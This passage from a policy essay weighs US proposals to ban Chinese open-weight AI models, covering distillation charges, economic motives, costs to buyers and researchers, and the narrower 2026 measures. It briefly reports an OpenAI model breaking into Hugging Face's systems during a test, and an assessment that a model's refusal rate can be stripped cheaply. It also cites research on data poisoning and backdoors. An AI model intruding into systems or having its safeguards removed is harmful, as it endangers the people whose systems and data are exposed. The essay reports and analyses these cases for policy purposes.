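At least one of the accusations looks doubtful. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, American officials alleged that it had trained the model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Just Security, Moonshot denied this, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have had much effect. China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The second claim is true, but it does not rebut the charge of fraud.

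The signatories of the industry letter call distillation a common and legitimate technique, and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful extraction. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Bill Huizenga that comes fairly close to that approach. Under the bill, the government would identify entities in China and Russia that use improper methods to copy American models, and consider sanctions against them.

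An honest distillation rule would go a little further in that direction by defining the forbidden conduct, such as using false identities to get around an account ban, and requiring evidence against each company. It would let the company respond, and it would apply to an American firm that did the same. The penalty could end when the company paid damages. The rule would not address security, because breaking another company's terms of use does not make a developer's model more likely to leak letters or leave out the purpose of a vigil.

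*Regulate, Don't Ban* suggests taking such claims to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block imports that infringe patents, copyrights or trade secrets. The commission might not be able to block downloads, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that its power over imported "articles" covers physical goods but not data sent electronically.

The committees also want scrutiny of American companies that sell labeled training data to Chinese laboratories. They cite a Forbes report that puts these sales at about $500 million a year. Banning the finished models from American offices would not stop this trade. If the problem is that it helps Chinese developers catch up, the government would need to restrict what American firms may export.

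### Help for American companies

Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave a more openly economic reason in a July letter to the Commerce Secretary. Concerned about American companies' growing reliance on Chinese models, he wrote that the United States must capture AI's "economic and geopolitical returns" (Cotton, 2026). A ban would serve this aim directly. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic.

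OpenAI and Anthropic would both profit from losing cheap competitors, but they have not lobbied accordingly. OpenAI signed the industry letter in support of open weights. Anthropic did not sign it. According to Just Security, Anthropic opposes a blanket ban on open weights but favors measures to stop companies in authoritarian states from distilling American models. It also supports safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

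If the aim is to help American developers, the honest way to do it is through subsidies, cheaper computing for startups, or a stated preference for American products in government purchasing. Voters and Congress could then see the cost. If officials instead justify a ban on security grounds, the cost is hidden in the bills of everyone who has to buy a more expensive model.

| Aim | A rule that fits it | Would an isolated copy of Qwen have to go? |
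|---|---|---|
| Less dependence on China | A tested replacement for each critical use, money for alternatives | No, if the office can switch quickly |
| Punishment for distillation | Penalties for developers that the government shows used fraud | Only if a penalty against Alibaba covered existing copies |
| Help for American firms | Subsidies or an open purchasing preference | No, though the next purchase might favor an American model |

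Officials seem to have mixed these aims. According to Tom's Hardware, government sources told Axios that they would highlight possible backdoors and weak security in Chinese models to get American companies to drop them. The warnings may still be accurate, but a company that hears them should ask for the test results.

Chinese commentators regard the security case as a pretext. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published in the Chinese Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who called the House inquiry political and predicted higher costs for American companies and consumers. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but American business groups agree with them about the costs.

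### The costs of a broad ban

A broad ban would cost private buyers money first. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told DW that for 98% of customers, the small advantage of the best American models over Kimi K3 isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times as much. MIT Sloan describes research estimating that the AI industry could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models wherever these perform better for less. The researchers extrapolated from the users of one service, OpenRouter, to a market of about $35 billion, so the figure is rough. It also includes savings from American and European open models, which would remain available under a ban on Chinese ones.

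A broad ban could even increase data risk. If the best American open-weight model is too weak for the permit office's work, the office will probably turn to a stronger American model that its developer offers only as a hosted service. Although an Ohio resident has good reason to prefer American servers to Chinese ones, the office would then be sending the letter about the ramp to another company's servers instead of keeping it in its own basement.

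A broad ban would prevent researchers from studying Chinese models or using them in other experiments. Anyone who wants to know whether Chinese models contain backdoors has to run them. Many experiments on American models' problems also use Chinese weights, because they are free and come in convenient sizes. Clarke and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to show that clean data can strengthen poisoned data, a result that matters to every developer. An Atlantic Council commentary calls a categorical ban imprudent and notes that American startups and scientists regularly use open models. An exemption for research would help universities, but a startup that tests a model one month and sells a product built on it the next would need to know when the exemption ended.

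The clearest example for defenders comes from Hugging Face, whose systems an OpenAI model broke into during a test in 2026. Hugging Face tried to analyze the intrusion data with an American closed model, but the model's safeguards flagged the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. The company then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure to analyze and respond to the attack, according to Just Security. The defenders needed a model that would process hacking material, though the same trait is a weakness when a criminal uses the model. An equally capable American open-weight model would have worked just as well, and an American provider could offer looser safeguards to security teams whose identity it has checked, but Hugging Face evidently had neither option during the attack.

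The chairmen can reply that the same openness also helps attackers. They cite an assessment that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The finding is serious, but attackers would ignore a ban on American users, so the ban would restrain only defenders.

BSA wants federal purchasing to judge systems on performance, security and fitness for purpose, and to tie responsibility to how an organization uses a model. This would protect Hugging Face and the isolated permit office. But a buyer may judge a system fit for purpose without knowing that it contains a flaw, and the chairmen worry most about hidden flaws. BSA's members sell software built on open models, so they would bear much of the cost of stricter rules.

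### What Washington considered and what it adopted

Axios reported that parts of the Trump administration had tried to introduce de facto bans on foreign open models before 2026, and that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List in 2025. The release of Kimi K3 revived these efforts. President Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

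*Regulate, Don't Ban* lists other measures that officials floated that summer: an emergency declaration restricting commercial transactions that involve Chinese models, a ban on the models in government systems, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and mandatory disclosure. A free download involves no payment or contract, so an order restricting transactions would have to define "transaction".

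The Entity List is poorly suited to a broad ban because it restricts exports to a listed organization, and someone who downloads a published model exports nothing to its developer. An Axios source expected a listing to prevent Americans from accessing a developer's models without a license, but Z.ai was already on the list when Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model. A listing might discourage use mainly by worrying companies' lawyers. Tom's Hardware says firms could get around even a strict ban on downloads by hosting the models through subsidiaries, although cloud providers' identity checks and American export controls would limit this.

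The federal government adopted measures narrower than a broad ban in 2026. The Homeland Security order removes DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies. The September advisory warns about distillation but does not forbid use of the resulting models. As of early December, there appears to be no general ban on private use. The House committees' November recommendations are not binding unless Congress or an agency acts on them.

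Government purchasing can still influence private companies. The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that experts think the DeepSeek order may affect which models software firms and cloud providers choose. A company that sells one product to both hospitals and federal agencies has little reason to maintain two versions. BSA evidently thinks wider limits remain possible. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reported on December 2 that the group was appealing to lawmakers again, arguing that companies in every sector benefit from the lower costs.
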